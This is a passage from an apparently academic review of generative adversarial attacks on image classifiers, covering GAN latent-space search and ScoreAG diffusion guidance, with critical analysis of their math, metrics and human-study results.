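The substitution assumes that an image generated under a class condition belongs to that class. This is riskier than the generator's average accuracy suggests, because the attacker keeps only the images that the classifier assigns to a different class. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit 2% of the time, and a classifier correctly identifies all of those digits but misreads 1% of the properly drawn ones. Out of 10,000 images, the attacker keeps 200 that the generator drew wrong and 98 that the classifier misread, so about two thirds of the apparent adversarial examples are the generator's mistakes. An attack that actively searches for errors may do better than this simple filtering, or it may move towards images that the generator drew wrong, so people have to label the results.

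### Searching a GAN for misclassified images

Song and colleagues built the first full attack of this kind, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers z into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The two improve by competing, which is what "adversarial" means here. Song and colleagues' GAN also has an auxiliary classifier that learns to predict the class of real and generated images, which trains the generator to make images that match the label it is given. After training, the attack keeps the generator fixed and changes only z.

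To make, say, a 3 that the target classifier labels 5, the program draws a random starting point z⁰ and then adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and the terms are as follows.

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)). This is small when the target classifier is confident that the generated 3 is a 5.
- L₁ is the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) over all the numbers in z. It is zero while each number stays within ε of its starting value and grows beyond that. Without it, every search might end at the same picture.
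- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)), where c is the auxiliary classifier. This is small when c still identifies the picture as a 3.

If the classifier hasn't given the target label after a set number of steps, between 100 and 500, the program starts again from a new random point. A variant also adds optimised noise to the image, up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets.

The L₁ term is a soft limit on distance, so it acts something like a ball in the space of z rather than of pixels. The L₂ term is a partial substitute for the oracle, and it helps only if c and f tend to make different mistakes, as the team hypothesised they do. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) object that forcing two classifiers to disagree lowers image quality, and that small moves in z can cause large or unrealistic changes.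 The first objection can't apply to the MNIST experiments, where λ₂ was zero and the attack relied on the generator alone to keep the right digit.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each image, and the majority vote became its true class. Workers could also answer "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate or fitted no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct, so the procedure is reliable for clear pictures. All five workers chose the same label for only about half of the adversarial images, so a unanimity rule like the one Brown and colleagues proposed would have discarded the rest.

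### Results against certified classifiers

The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certificates of robustness, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. For each digit, the program made 1,000 images that the classifier misclassified as any other digit. People labeled 86.6% of the images made against Raghunathan's classifier as the intended digit, and 88.8% of those made against Kolter and Wong's.

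The figures that the paper calls success rates measure how often the generator kept to its intended class among images that had already fooled the classifier, not how often a search succeeded. They differ greatly between digits. People recognised about 96% of the intended 8s for both classifiers, but only 48.3% and 57.3% of the intended 1s, so about half of the supposed adversarial examples for that digit were failures of the generator.

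Song and colleagues say that their results don't break the certificates. Each certificate covers only ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 to one particular image. Within that limit, no attack can succeed more than 5.8% of the time against Kolter and Wong's classifier, or 35.0% against Raghunathan's. A newly generated digit is usually far from any certified image. Dunn and colleagues, who later built their own GAN attack on MNIST, picked ten generated digits that resembled the training images and found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance to any training image was 0.838. Running the certificate's calculation on a generated 4 that the classifier labels 9 wouldn't help either, since at best it would prove that the neighbouring images are also labelled 9.

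A norm-bounded attack can reach similar rates if the limit is large enough. PGD fooled Raghunathan's classifier on 86.0% of images at a limit of 0.31, and Kolter and Wong's classifier on 83.5% of images at a limit of 0.2. Song and colleagues then paired adversarial images with real MNIST digits and asked workers to pick out the fake. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Classifier under attack | Workers spotted the enlarged PGD changes | Workers spotted the generated digits |
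|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits are harder to spot, especially for Raghunathan's classifier, but people still spotted more than three quarters of them. Most of these images keep the intended class, but as a group they are far from realistic.

### Results against adversarially trained classifiers

For classifiers with adversarial training, the team took on the harder task of making the classifier give a chosen wrong label, with 100 images for each pair of true and target classes. Besides MNIST, they used SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers, and CelebA, which has celebrity faces that the classifier had to label female or male. They chose these tasks because workers would find them less ambiguous than CIFAR-10.

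| Dataset | PGD success within its limit | Generated images with the intended class | The same, with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Song and colleagues warn that the PGD column isn't directly comparable with the others, because PGD could aim for any wrong label and had to keep its changes small. The percentages also have different denominators. The PGD column gives the share of test images on which the attack fooled the classifier, while the other columns give the share of already misclassified images that people accepted, so the gap between 10.4% and 85.2% doesn't mean that the GAN attack is eight times as strong. The experiment does show that each of these classifiers makes many mistakes on recognisable pictures that are far from the images used to test its robustness.

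The team also tested other classifiers on the images made to fool the adversarially trained MNIST network, leaving out those that people had rejected. Without added noise, an ordinary network with the same architecture still labelled 95.1% of the images correctly, and two networks of another design labelled about 93% correctly. So most of the images exploit a weakness specific to the attacked network rather than being odd digits that any classifier would misread. With added noise, the images fooled other classifiers more often, and the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's classifier fell to 63.0%, from 98.2% on ordinary digits.

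### How far the generator can be trusted

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the classifier to fail before the generator does. The generator turns a short list of numbers, z, into many pixels, while the classifier turns many pixels into a few outputs. For a random linear function with bounded weights, they prove a limit on how much a small change in the inputs can alter the average output. This limit rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. A small change in z should therefore alter the picture only slightly, while a small change in the picture can alter the classifier's answer a lot. They call their assumptions strong and haven't proved the result for non-linear networks. The argument can't be relied on for every class, since people didn't recognise some of the images intended as 1s.

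Direct tests also show that selecting misclassified images can make their intended labels less reliable. Dunn and colleagues selected images from an ordinary GAN that a provably robust MNIST classifier got wrong. People labeled only 66% of these images as the intended digit. The figure rose to 80% when the researchers trained the GAN further to make images that both looked real and fooled the classifier. This fits the earlier calculation, in which filtering a generator's output also collects images where it failed to draw the intended label. *Defuse* (2021) reports a milder sign of the same problem on MNIST and SVHN, where annotators agreed slightly less about generated images from regions that the classifier gets wrong.

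ImageNet is harder for the generator even before an attack begins. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) generated pictures with the GAN BigGAN and kept those that the classifier assigned to the intended class. In a typical run, five judges rejected about 53 of about 192 of these unaltered pictures by majority vote. The researchers excluded the rejected pictures and ran the attack on the rest. The judges who had accepted each original then voted on the altered version.

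## Steering a score-based model to synthesise misclassified images

The GAN attacks search for an input that makes a trained generator produce a misclassified image. ScoreAG's synthesis attack instead steers the image towards a wrong label at every step of the reverse process that generates it.

### From a condition to a gradient

Let y be the class that the picture should belong to, such as horse, and ỹ the wrong label that the classifier f should give it, such as deer. Kollovieh and colleagues state the goal as sampling from

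p(x₀ | y, f(x₀) = ỹ)

which is the distribution of finished images x₀ that belong to class y and that f labels ỹ.

One could produce misclassified images without guidance by generating horses and keeping those that f classifies as deer, but this is slow. If f misclassifies 5% of the generated horses and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, it will classify only about one horse in 180 as a deer. Guidance makes these images more frequent by changing the score that the sampler follows.

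At each noise level, the sampler needs the score of those noisy images xₜ that will end up with the label ỹ. Bayes' rule gives their density as

p(xₜ | y, ỹ) = p(xₜ | y) · p(ỹ | xₜ, y) / p(ỹ | y)

where ỹ is now short for the event f(x₀) = ỹ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The last factor doesn't depend on xₜ, so it disappears when one takes the gradient with respect to xₜ, which leaves

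∇ log p(xₜ | y, ỹ) = ∇ log p(xₜ | y) + ∇ log p(ỹ | xₜ, y)

The first term is the class-conditional score, which a trained network already supplies. The second is the guidance term, which Kollovieh and colleagues multiply by a guidance scale, s_y. Bayes' rule gives s_y = 1. Larger values strengthen the attack, roughly as if the probability of ỹ were raised to the power s_y.

The guidance term contains the probability that an image now at xₜ will have the label ỹ once it is finished. Many finished images are still possible at that point, so the probability is an average over all of them:

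p(ỹ | xₜ, y) = E[ p(ỹ | x₀) ], with x₀ drawn from the finished images of class y that xₜ could become

This step relies on xₜ adding no information about the classifier's answer once x₀ is known. In practice, the softmax probability that f gives to ỹ serves as p(ỹ | x₀). The predicted label itself wouldn't work because it is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no direction to follow.

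### Replacing the average with one prediction

Estimating an average by drawing samples takes a lot of computation here because each sample is a finished image. As Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) point out in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, drawing one means running the reverse process from the current noise level to zero. If the sampler takes 500 steps and the attacker wants 100 finished images at each step, with 250 steps left on average, making a single picture takes 12.5 million passes through the network.

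ScoreAG replaces the whole set of possible finished images with one image, the one-step prediction. When t is the standard deviation of the added noise, the prediction is

x̂₀ = xₜ + t² · S(xₜ, t, y)

where S is the network's class-conditional score. This is also where the sampler would land if it took the deterministic version of the reverse equation in one leap from t to zero. The attack then sets

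p(ỹ | xₜ, y) ≈ p(ỹ | x̂₀)

so that one pass through the score network and one through the classifier are enough. The guidance term pushes log p(ỹ | x̂₀) up, which is the same as pushing the cross-entropy towards ỹ down. (Kollovieh and colleagues write that it maximises the cross-entropy, but that would drive the image away from the wrong label.)

The approximation also lets the attacker use the classifier without retraining it. In the usual form of classifier guidance, which Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced in 2021, the classifier receives the noisy image, so it must be trained specially on images at every noise level. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) notes that ordinary classifiers aren't robust to Gaussian noise, and likewise gives them the predicted clean image instead.

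Using the classifier under attack, f, for guidance saves training a separate network on noisy images, which is useful even to someone who only wants good pictures. An attacker has a further reason to prefer it, because guidance from f leads to images that f misclassifies, while the separate network would make different mistakes.

### The sampling loop

For the CIFAR experiments, Kollovieh and colleagues use a sampler by Tero Karras and colleagues in which t is the standard deviation of the noise and falls from 80 to 0. The noise levels are closer together near the end, so t has already fallen to about 2.5 halfway through the steps. With consistent signs, the loop runs as follows.

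1. Start from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 80.
2. Optionally, add a little fresh noise to the current image x, which raises t slightly.
3. Run the score network on x with the label y to get the score S, and compute x̂ = x + t²S.
4. Run the classifier on x̂ and compute log p(ỹ | x̂). Propagate its gradient back through the classifier and then through the score network, down to x. Call the result G.
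5. Set d = −t(S + s_y·G).
6. Move to the next lower noise level t′ by setting x′ = x + (t′ − t)d.
7. Unless t′ is zero, repeat steps 3 to 5 at x′ to get a second direction d′, and replace x′ with x + (t′ − t)(d + d′)/2.
8. Continue from x′ until the noise level is zero.

Both t′ − t and −t are negative, so their product is positive and the image moves along the guided score S + s_y·G. The pseudocode in the paper leaves out the minus sign in step 5. Without it, the image would move towards less probable pictures. The pseudocode also assigns the second direction in step 7 to the image instead of to d′. Step 7 corrects for the curve in the path between the two noise levels, but needs a second pass through both networks.

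In practice, Kollovieh and colleagues also divide the guidance scale by t, so the guidance has an eightieth of its nominal weight at t = 80 and ten times its nominal weight at t = 0.1. The guidance therefore acts mostly in the later steps, when x̂ already looks like a particular picture.

The route that the gradient takes in step 4 matters too. Burns and Fridovich-Keil give a formula that links the slope of the one-step prediction to the spread of the possible finished images. For the noising used here, it implies that

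G = (1/t²) · C · ∇ log p(ỹ | x̂)

where C is the covariance matrix of the finished images that x could become and the gradient on the right is with respect to the pixels of x̂. The matrix works as a filter. If the plausible finished horses differ in the colour of their coats, C lets a change in coat colour through. If none of them has a certain speckled pattern, C suppresses the speckle even when the classifier reacts strongly to it. An ordinary attack such as PGD follows the pixel gradient without any such filter. However, the network only estimates C implicitly, so some of the speckle may get through.

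### The guidance scale in one dimension

An example that replaces the image with a single number x shows what the guidance scale does. Let the class density be the standard normal, N(0,1). The classifier gives the correct label below 1.5 and the label ỹ above it, but the true class changes only at 3, so valid adversarial examples lie between 1.5 and 3. Let the probability of ỹ grow in proportion to exp(2x), ignoring that a real probability levels off at 1.

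The score of N(0,1) is −x, and the gradient of log exp(2x) is 2. With a guidance scale of s, the guided score is −x + 2s = −(x − 2s), which is the score of N(2s,1). The same holds at every noise level t. The class score is then −x/(1 + t²), the one-step prediction is x/(1 + t²) and the guidance is 2s/(1 + t²). The class score and the guidance add up to the score of N(2s,1) with the same noise added, so guidance at a constant scale s shifts the whole bell curve to the right by 2s.

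| Scale s | Still labelled correctly | Valid adversarial examples | True class changed | Valid share of those labelled ỹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 29% | 2% | 93% |
| 1 | 31% | 53% | 16% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 15% | 84% | 15% |

The share of valid adversarial examples peaks at about 55%, when s is 1.125, and then falls sharply as s increases. The share of samples that the classifier labels ỹ keeps rising, from 7% to 69% and then to 99%. This second share alone would overstate the attack's success, because at s = 2 most samples have crossed the true boundary and the classifier is right to label them ỹ.

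The last column shows why it can be worth using weak guidance and discarding the samples not labelled ỹ, a procedure known as rejection sampling. At s = 0.5, the attacker draws about three samples for each one labelled ỹ, and 93% of the kept samples are valid. With no guidance, 98% are valid, but each kept sample takes about 15 draws.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Kollovieh and colleagues ran the attack against a Wide ResNet classifier without adversarial training, at scales from 0 to 1. They measured how often the classifier still gave the intended label y, and they checked the images using the FID. The FID measures the distance between the generated images and the real test images by comparing statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from each set. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike.

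With s_y = 0, the classifier did almost as well on the generated images as on real photographs, which suggests that the generated images usually match their intended classes. At s_y = 0.125, accuracy fell substantially while the FID stayed low. The images remained coherent up to about s_y = 0.5, and the changes looked like subtle modifications rather than random noise. In one series, the classifier came to label a horse as an automobile, a truck as a ship and a deer as a horse. At s_y = 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped below the 10% expected from random guessing, but by then the images were visibly worse and the FID had risen.

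The large effect of such a weak push fits the earlier explanation of adversarial examples, in which many tiny changes add up in an ordinary classifier's output. Values of s_y don't correspond to values of s in the one-dimensional example, because the attack divides its scale by t and real classifiers have much steeper slopes in some places than in others.

As in the one-dimensional example, accuracy doesn't distinguish a valid adversarial example from an image that has changed class. The FID doesn't either, because it compares whole sets of images and ignores their labels. If the images intended as horses showed deer and vice versa, the FID could be the same as if every image showed its intended class.

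Kollovieh and colleagues recommend rejection sampling at low scales to preserve image quality, especially when the images are for adversarial training. The generator can produce any number of images because it can always start from new noise. They used this procedure, with s_y = 0.125, for the synthesised images in their human study, where the majority of raters chose the intended class for 70% of the images that fooled the classifier.

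For ImageNet they used DiT, a latent diffusion model, guided by a classifier that takes latents as input instead of pixels. They show synthesised pictures for the class "indigo bunting", a small blue bird, all of which the classifier assigned to other classes. Most show the right bird and look realistic, but the team selected them, so they don't indicate how often the attack produces images this good.

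### The error of the one-step prediction

In the one-dimensional example, the one-step prediction causes no error in the gradient. The exact average of exp(2x₀) equals exp(2x̂₀) multiplied by a factor that depends only on t, and the gradient removes that factor. This result depends on the exponential form, and the prediction can fail for other classifiers. Suppose a noisy value could become either −1 or +1 with equal chance, and the classifier gives the label ỹ only near 0. The true probability of ỹ is zero, but the one-step prediction is the average, 0, where the classifier assigns ỹ a probability close to 1. With images, a noisy blob might become a horse facing left or a horse facing right. The average of the two is a blur with a head at each end, and the classifier's output for that blur is a poor guide to its output for either horse.

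The error shrinks as the noise falls, and *A Score-based Generative Solver for PDE-constrained Inverse Problems with Complex Priors* (2024) argues that it tends to zero at the end of the process. By then, however, the early steps have fixed the layout of the picture.

Most measurements of the approximation's error come from image reconstruction, where diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) uses the same approximation to recover a picture from a blurred or incomplete one. The DPS guidance term pulls the one-step prediction towards agreement with the blurred or incomplete image instead of towards a label.

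Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, tested DPS on 512×512 ImageNet photographs that they had shrunk by a factor of eight. Because the exact conditional score is unknown, they used the output of StableSR, a strong model trained to enlarge images, as a stand-in. If DPS approximated the conditional score well, its guided score should be closer to StableSR's than the unguided score is. With almost every setting, it was much further away. DPS was marginally closer only with a very weak guidance scale of 0.05 in the noisier half of the process, and at that scale it didn't reconstruct the photographs properly.

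The second test needs no reference model. It uses the fact that any true score averages zero over its own distribution. At the first step, the average was about 0.4 in absolute value for both the plain score and StableSR's, and 5.86 for DPS at the scale that gave the best pictures.

So the setting that produced the best pictures had the worst score. Xu and colleagues propose that DPS moves towards the most probable image that fits the measurement, rather than sampling from all the images that fit. This would also explain their third finding, that repeated runs of DPS on the same input gave much less varied results than repeated runs of StableSR.

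Burns and Fridovich-Keil studied how such errors arise by replacing the learned distribution with a finite set of examples, which let them approximate the right answer as closely as they liked by adding more examples. They found that DPS gives the guidance too much or too little weight at intermediate steps, depending on the guidance scale. Too little can produce images that are plausible under the model but contradict the measurement, and too much can produce images that fit the measurement but are implausible under the model. This happens even with a simple measurement if the plausible images form several separate clusters, as the pictures of any ordinary class surely do.

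More accurate methods exist, but they need more computation. One option is to replace the single prediction with a Gaussian cloud around it. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this works in one dimension but fails for images. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all the cloud's points lie on a thin shell at a fixed distance from its centre, and that shell may contain no plausible image. *Noise Conditional Variational Score Distillation* (2025) describes the errors of both the single point and the Gaussian as irreducible, and adds that methods which become exact in the limit need many passes through the network. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) reviews another family with firm theoretical foundations, sequential Monte Carlo, which processes many candidate images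 together and repeatedly gives more weight to those that best fit the condition.

Much of this error doesn't matter to an attacker, who can easily check whether a finished image fools the classifier by running the classifier on it, and who doesn't need to find such images in the right proportions. The error matters more for Kollovieh and colleagues' claim that ScoreAG gives a more comprehensive assessment because it samples from the distribution of semantics-preserving adversarial examples. If guidance with one-step predictions pushes samples towards a few images, as Xu and colleagues found for reconstruction, ScoreAG may leave large parts of that distribution unexplored. Its success rate is not a reliable estimate of the share of all horse images that the classifier gets wrong.

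### Misleading gradients from ordinary classifiers

Even with a perfect one-step prediction, a classifier that is almost always right can have a gradient that is useless for guidance. Suppose that a ripple of 0.001 · sin(10,000x) is added to a smooth log-probability. The value changes by at most 0.001, too little to show up in an accuracy test, but the slope changes by as much as 10. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) proves that this can happen, using an example of a classifier with a small error but severely misaligned guidance. With additional assumptions about the classifier's smoothness, a small error does ensure good guidance.

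Shen and colleagues show that training on noisy images provides some of this smoothness. If a loss between 0 and C is averaged over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the average can't change by more than about 0.8 × C/σ per unit of distance, however jagged the original loss was. A classifier trained on noisy images learns something like this average. ScoreAG uses an ordinary classifier, which isn't smoothed in this way.

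To make the difference visible, they started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch" without a diffusion model. The result resembled the bird when they used a classifier trained on noisy images or one with adversarial training, but an ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. They then used the ResNet-50 to steer an ImageNet diffusion model towards the indigo bunting, the same bird that Kollovieh and colleagues synthesised. The classifier's loss oscillated while the noise was high and then fell quickly, reaching a low level even in a run that failed to produce the bird.

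Shen and colleagues regard this as a defect, and they reduce it by averaging the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the predicted image. But the same behaviour makes ScoreAG's attack possible. The classifier must label the picture "deer" while it still shows a horse, so guidance that actually turned the horse into a deer would ruin the adversarial example. A gradient made of meaningless patterns is more likely to cause this misclassification than one that adds antlers. By the same reasoning, a classifier whose gradients do resemble the target class should be harder to fool without changing what the picture shows.

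Meaningless patterns can spoil the picture, so the generative model has to limit them.

### How firmly the model holds the image

Kollovieh and colleagues write that ScoreAG constrains the adversarial images to the data manifold of the generative model, the thin region where realistic images lie. This constraint is much looser than a norm ball, because ScoreAG has no projection step like PGD's. It moves the image along the sum of two vectors, one towards more probable pictures of class y and one towards the label ỹ. In the one-dimensional example, the two vectors cancel out at x = 2s, so a large enough scale s can take the image to any point, however improbable.

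*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) explains why the balance is most fragile early on. The pull towards realistic images is weakest when the picture is almost pure noise and becomes dominant only near the end. The one-step prediction can also be least accurate early on, depending on what the network learned to output. Many networks predict the noise, so the sampler must subtract it and rescale the result to get the clean image. If the mixture is 1% clean image and 99% noise, rescaling multiplies any error in the predicted noise by 99. A network that outputs the clean image directly avoids this amplification.

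One experiment tested whether guided samples stay on the data manifold, using artificial data made of two crossed lines in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. A sample counted as on the manifold if it fell within the distance of a line that contains 95% of the real data, so a perfect sampler would score about 95%. Under strong guidance in 512 dimensions, the network that predicted clean data scored 93.3%, compared with 21.5% for the one that predicted the difference between the data and the noise, and 0.5% for the one that predicted the noise. The choice of output must explain the gap, because the networks had the same architecture and training.

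The differences were smaller on real images. Lee and Lee steered ImageNet models towards 143 species of birds and judged the results with a separate classifier, so that fooling the guiding classifier wouldn't by itself count as a success. They also computed the FID between the guided images and real photographs of the target species. At the same accuracy of about 26.6%, the FID was 32.9 for a model that predicts clean images and 38.1 for DiT, which predicts noise and is the model that ScoreAG uses for ImageNet. The two models also differ in size, and only DiT works on latents, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with the crossed lines.

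Lee and Lee surveyed 17 recent papers on this type of guidance and found that 15 reported no measure that would detect off-manifold images. If accuracy is the only measure, such images count as successes as long as the classifier gives them the intended label.

An image can also stay realistic but leave its class, and how often this happens depends mainly on the quality of the generator. In the one-dimensional example, the class density N(0,1) places 0.13% of its samples beyond the true boundary at 3. These are like the generator's own mistakes, such as drawing a deer when asked for a horse. With guidance at s = 2, they make up 84% of the samples. If the class density were zero beyond 3, exact sampling at the same scale would leave 96% of the samples valid.

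## Changing an existing photograph while keeping its content

ScoreAG's transformation attack takes a photograph x* of class y that the classifier labels correctly, and aims to produce a similar picture that the classifier labels ỹ. Like ScoreAG's synthesis attack, which can produce any image of the class, it starts from pure noise and runs the whole reverse process. The photograph influences the process only through a second guidance term, which pulls the one-step prediction towards x* at every step.

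### From a photograph to a squared error

Kollovieh and colleagues write the goal as sampling from

p(x₀ | y, f(x₀) = ỹ, x*)

Bayes' rule works as it did for synthesis and gives

∇ log p(xₜ | y, ỹ, x*) = ∇ log p(xₜ | y) + ∇ log p(x*, ỹ | xₜ, y)

They then assume that x* and ỹ are independent given xₜ. This splits the last term in two, and each part gets its own guidance scale:

s_x · ∇ log p(x* | xₜ, y) + s_y · ∇ log p(ỹ | xₜ, y)

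The s_y part is the guidance term from synthesis. The s_x part contains the probability of a photograph that already exists, which makes sense if one treats x* as a noisy copy of the finished image. The probability is then high when xₜ is on its way to something close to x*. Kollovieh and colleagues model it as a Gaussian centred on the one-step prediction x̂₀, with a variance of 1 for every pixel value. The logarithm of that Gaussian is

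log p(x* | xₜ, y) ≈ −½ ‖x* − x̂₀‖² + constant

so raising the probability means lowering the squared error between the photograph and the prediction. With respect to x̂₀, the gradient is simply x* − x̂₀, the arrow from the prediction to the photograph.

Multiplying this term by s_x is equivalent to dividing the variance by s_x. Since the team also divides the scales by the noise level t, the variance is effectively t/s_x. When s_x is 48, the standard deviation is about 1.3 at t = 80 and 0.05 at t = 0.1, in the model's pixel units. The early steps therefore allow a prediction that looks little like the photograph, which is sensible because early predictions are blurry. The last steps require a close match.

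Only one step of the sampling loop changes. At x̂₀, the program adds the vector towards the photograph, weighted by s_x, to the classifier's gradient, weighted by s_y. One backward pass through the score network then propagates the sum to the noisy image.

This is a special case of the guidance term in DPS, the image-reconstruction method, where the measurement is the whole photograph. It also reintroduces the ℓ2 norm, but as a penalty rather than a limit, so the image can still change a lot if the class score and the classifier's gradient outweigh the penalty.

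Any other differentiable measure of similarity can serve as guidance. In one variant, Kollovieh and colleagues add LPIPS as a third term, with a scale of 48 on the CIFAR datasets, and keep the squared error at its usual strength. This cut the average LPIPS distance from the originals by a factor of seven on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on TinyImageNet, and the attack still fooled the classifier on practically every image. A low LPIPS distance is weaker evidence of similarity here than for an attack that doesn't optimise it directly, because LPIPS is computed by a neural network that may miss some differences between images.

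### Independence of the photograph and the target label

The independence assumption is a claim about probabilities, and it is generally false. Kollovieh and colleagues say it implies that ỹ should not influence the core semantics of the given image, but that describes what they want from the attack. Suppose a noisy image could become either of two finished pictures with equal chance. One matches the photograph, and the classifier labels it correctly. The other looks quite different, and the classifier labels it ỹ. A match and the label ỹ each have a chance of one half, so independence would put the chance of both at one quarter, but it is zero because neither picture has both.

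Multiplying the probability that a picture is close to x* by the probability that it is misclassified usually overstates how often both happen together, because the classifier gets x* right and so tends to get pictures close to it right as well.

Formally, the independence assumption adds no error beyond what the one-step prediction already causes. The prediction replaces all the possible finished images with a single image x̂₀, so no variation is left through which the match and the label could be related, and their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities.

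### Balancing the two scales

With both scales at zero, the loop is an ordinary diffusion sampler. With s_x = 0 and a positive s_y, it becomes the synthesis attack and produces a picture unrelated to the photograph. With s_y = 0 and a positive s_x, it copies the photograph without making it adversarial, which is essentially how ScoreAG purifies images, although purification has no class label. Kollovieh and colleagues illustrate the range between these extremes on an adversarially trained classifier. At s_y = 8, raising s_x from 0 to 1 gradually turns an unrelated picture into something close to the original. At s_x = 0.25, raising s_y from 0 to 48 moves the picture steadily away from the original.

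The one-dimensional example from the synthesis attack, in which valid adversarial examples lie between 1.5 and 3, shows why both scales matter. Let the photograph be x* = 1. Exact sampling with both guidance terms then gives a bell curve centred at (2s_y + s_x)/(1 + s_x) with standard deviation 1/√(1 + s_x). The following results are for s_y = 3.

| s_x | Centre | Standard deviation | Still labelled correctly | Valid adversarial examples | True class changed |
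|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.2% | 24% | 76% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 6.7% | 86.6% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 24 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 93% | 7% | 0% |

The pull towards the photograph must be strong enough to preserve the true class but weak enough for the attack to succeed. At an intermediate strength, 87% of the samples are valid, compared with at most 55% for synthesis in the same example, so having a photograph of known class makes the attacker's task much easier. However, the samples become less varied as s_x grows, because the standard deviation shrinks.

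Because nobody knows in advance how large s_y must be for a given photograph, Kollovieh and colleagues start with a moderate value. If the classifier still gives the right label, they raise s_y and run the attack again. On the CIFAR datasets, they start with s_y = 32 and s_x = 48. They list "increments" of 20 for these datasets and 4 for ImageNet, which could mean the size of each increase or the number of increases allowed. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers with adversarial training, they skip this procedure and use fixed values of s_x = 48 and s_y = 80.

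Repeating the attack with a larger s_y until it succeeds is legitimate for an attacker who can run the classifier, and it avoids using an unnecessarily large s_y on most photographs. But the photographs that need the most attempts get the largest s_y, so they are the most likely to end up in another class. In the one-dimensional example with s_x = 3, the true class changes for 7% of samples at s_y = 3 and for 69% at s_y = 5. A check of images made at one fixed s_y, such as the human study of ScoreAG's transformed images, doesn't cover images that fool the classifier only after s_y is raised.

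### How far the CIFAR images move

Kollovieh and colleagues tried ten combinations of the two scales on each CIFAR dataset and measured the classifier's robust accuracy and the median ℓ2 distance between the attacked images and their originals.

| s_y | s_x | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Median ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | Median ℓ2, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 16 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 1.12 | 1.09 |
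| 48 | 32 | 0.23% | 0.02% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 48 | 48 | 0.32% | 0.03% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 48 | 64 | 0.34% | 0.04% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 48 | 0.22% | 0.17% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 96 | 0.28% | 0.03% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 96 | 48 | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 96 | 64 | 0.11% | 0.21% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 96 | 96 | 0.13% | 0.34% | 0.35 | 0.30 |

At s_y = 48 on CIFAR-10, raising s_x from 16 to 64 cuts the median distance from 1.12 to 0.43. Robust accuracy rises only from 0.10% to 0.34%, a difference of 24 images in a test set of 10,000. An attacker can therefore stay much closer to the originals and succeed almost as often, at least against a classifier without adversarial training.

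A larger s_y strengthens the attack on CIFAR-10, as expected, but often weakens it on CIFAR-100. At s_x = 96, for example, raising s_y from 64 to 96 increases robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.03% to 0.34%. These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion.

The distances hardly depend on s_y. Doubling it from 48 to 96 at s_x = 48 raises the CIFAR-10 median from 0.49 to 0.51. This is probably partly because, unlike in the one-dimensional example, the classifier's pull fades once it is confident in the wrong label, since log p(ỹ) can't rise above zero. Another likely reason is that much of the distance would be there even without the classifier's pull, because the sampler rebuilds the photograph from noise and never copies it perfectly. A run with s_y = 0 would measure this error, but the comparison doesn't include one.

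For the benchmark against other attacks, the team set s_x to 48. The median distances listed for that value are all about 0.5, the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR images. The benchmark's starting value of s_y = 32 isn't among the listed combinations, but s_y has so little effect on distance that the median there is presumably similar. Roughly half the images in an "unrestricted" attack would therefore satisfy the ℓ2 limit, and many of the others would lie just outside it. Some of the images within the ℓ2 limit may still exceed the ℓ∞ limit, because a few strongly altered pixels are enough to break it. The CIFAR benchmark results are mostly evidence about small changes. Getting most images clearly outside the ℓ2 limit requires lowering s_x to 32 or 16.

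The human study used s_x = 16 and s_y = 48, for which the table lists a median distance of 1.12. Yet Kollovieh and colleagues report that the study's 50 transformed images were on average 0.68 from their originals, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A mean and median differ by at most one standard deviation, so the median for those 50 images was at most 0.92. A random sample of 50 is very unlikely to fall that far below the table's median, and Kollovieh and colleagues don't explain the difference. The study's images may have been closer to the usual limit than we would expect from its settings.

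### A shark without its fish

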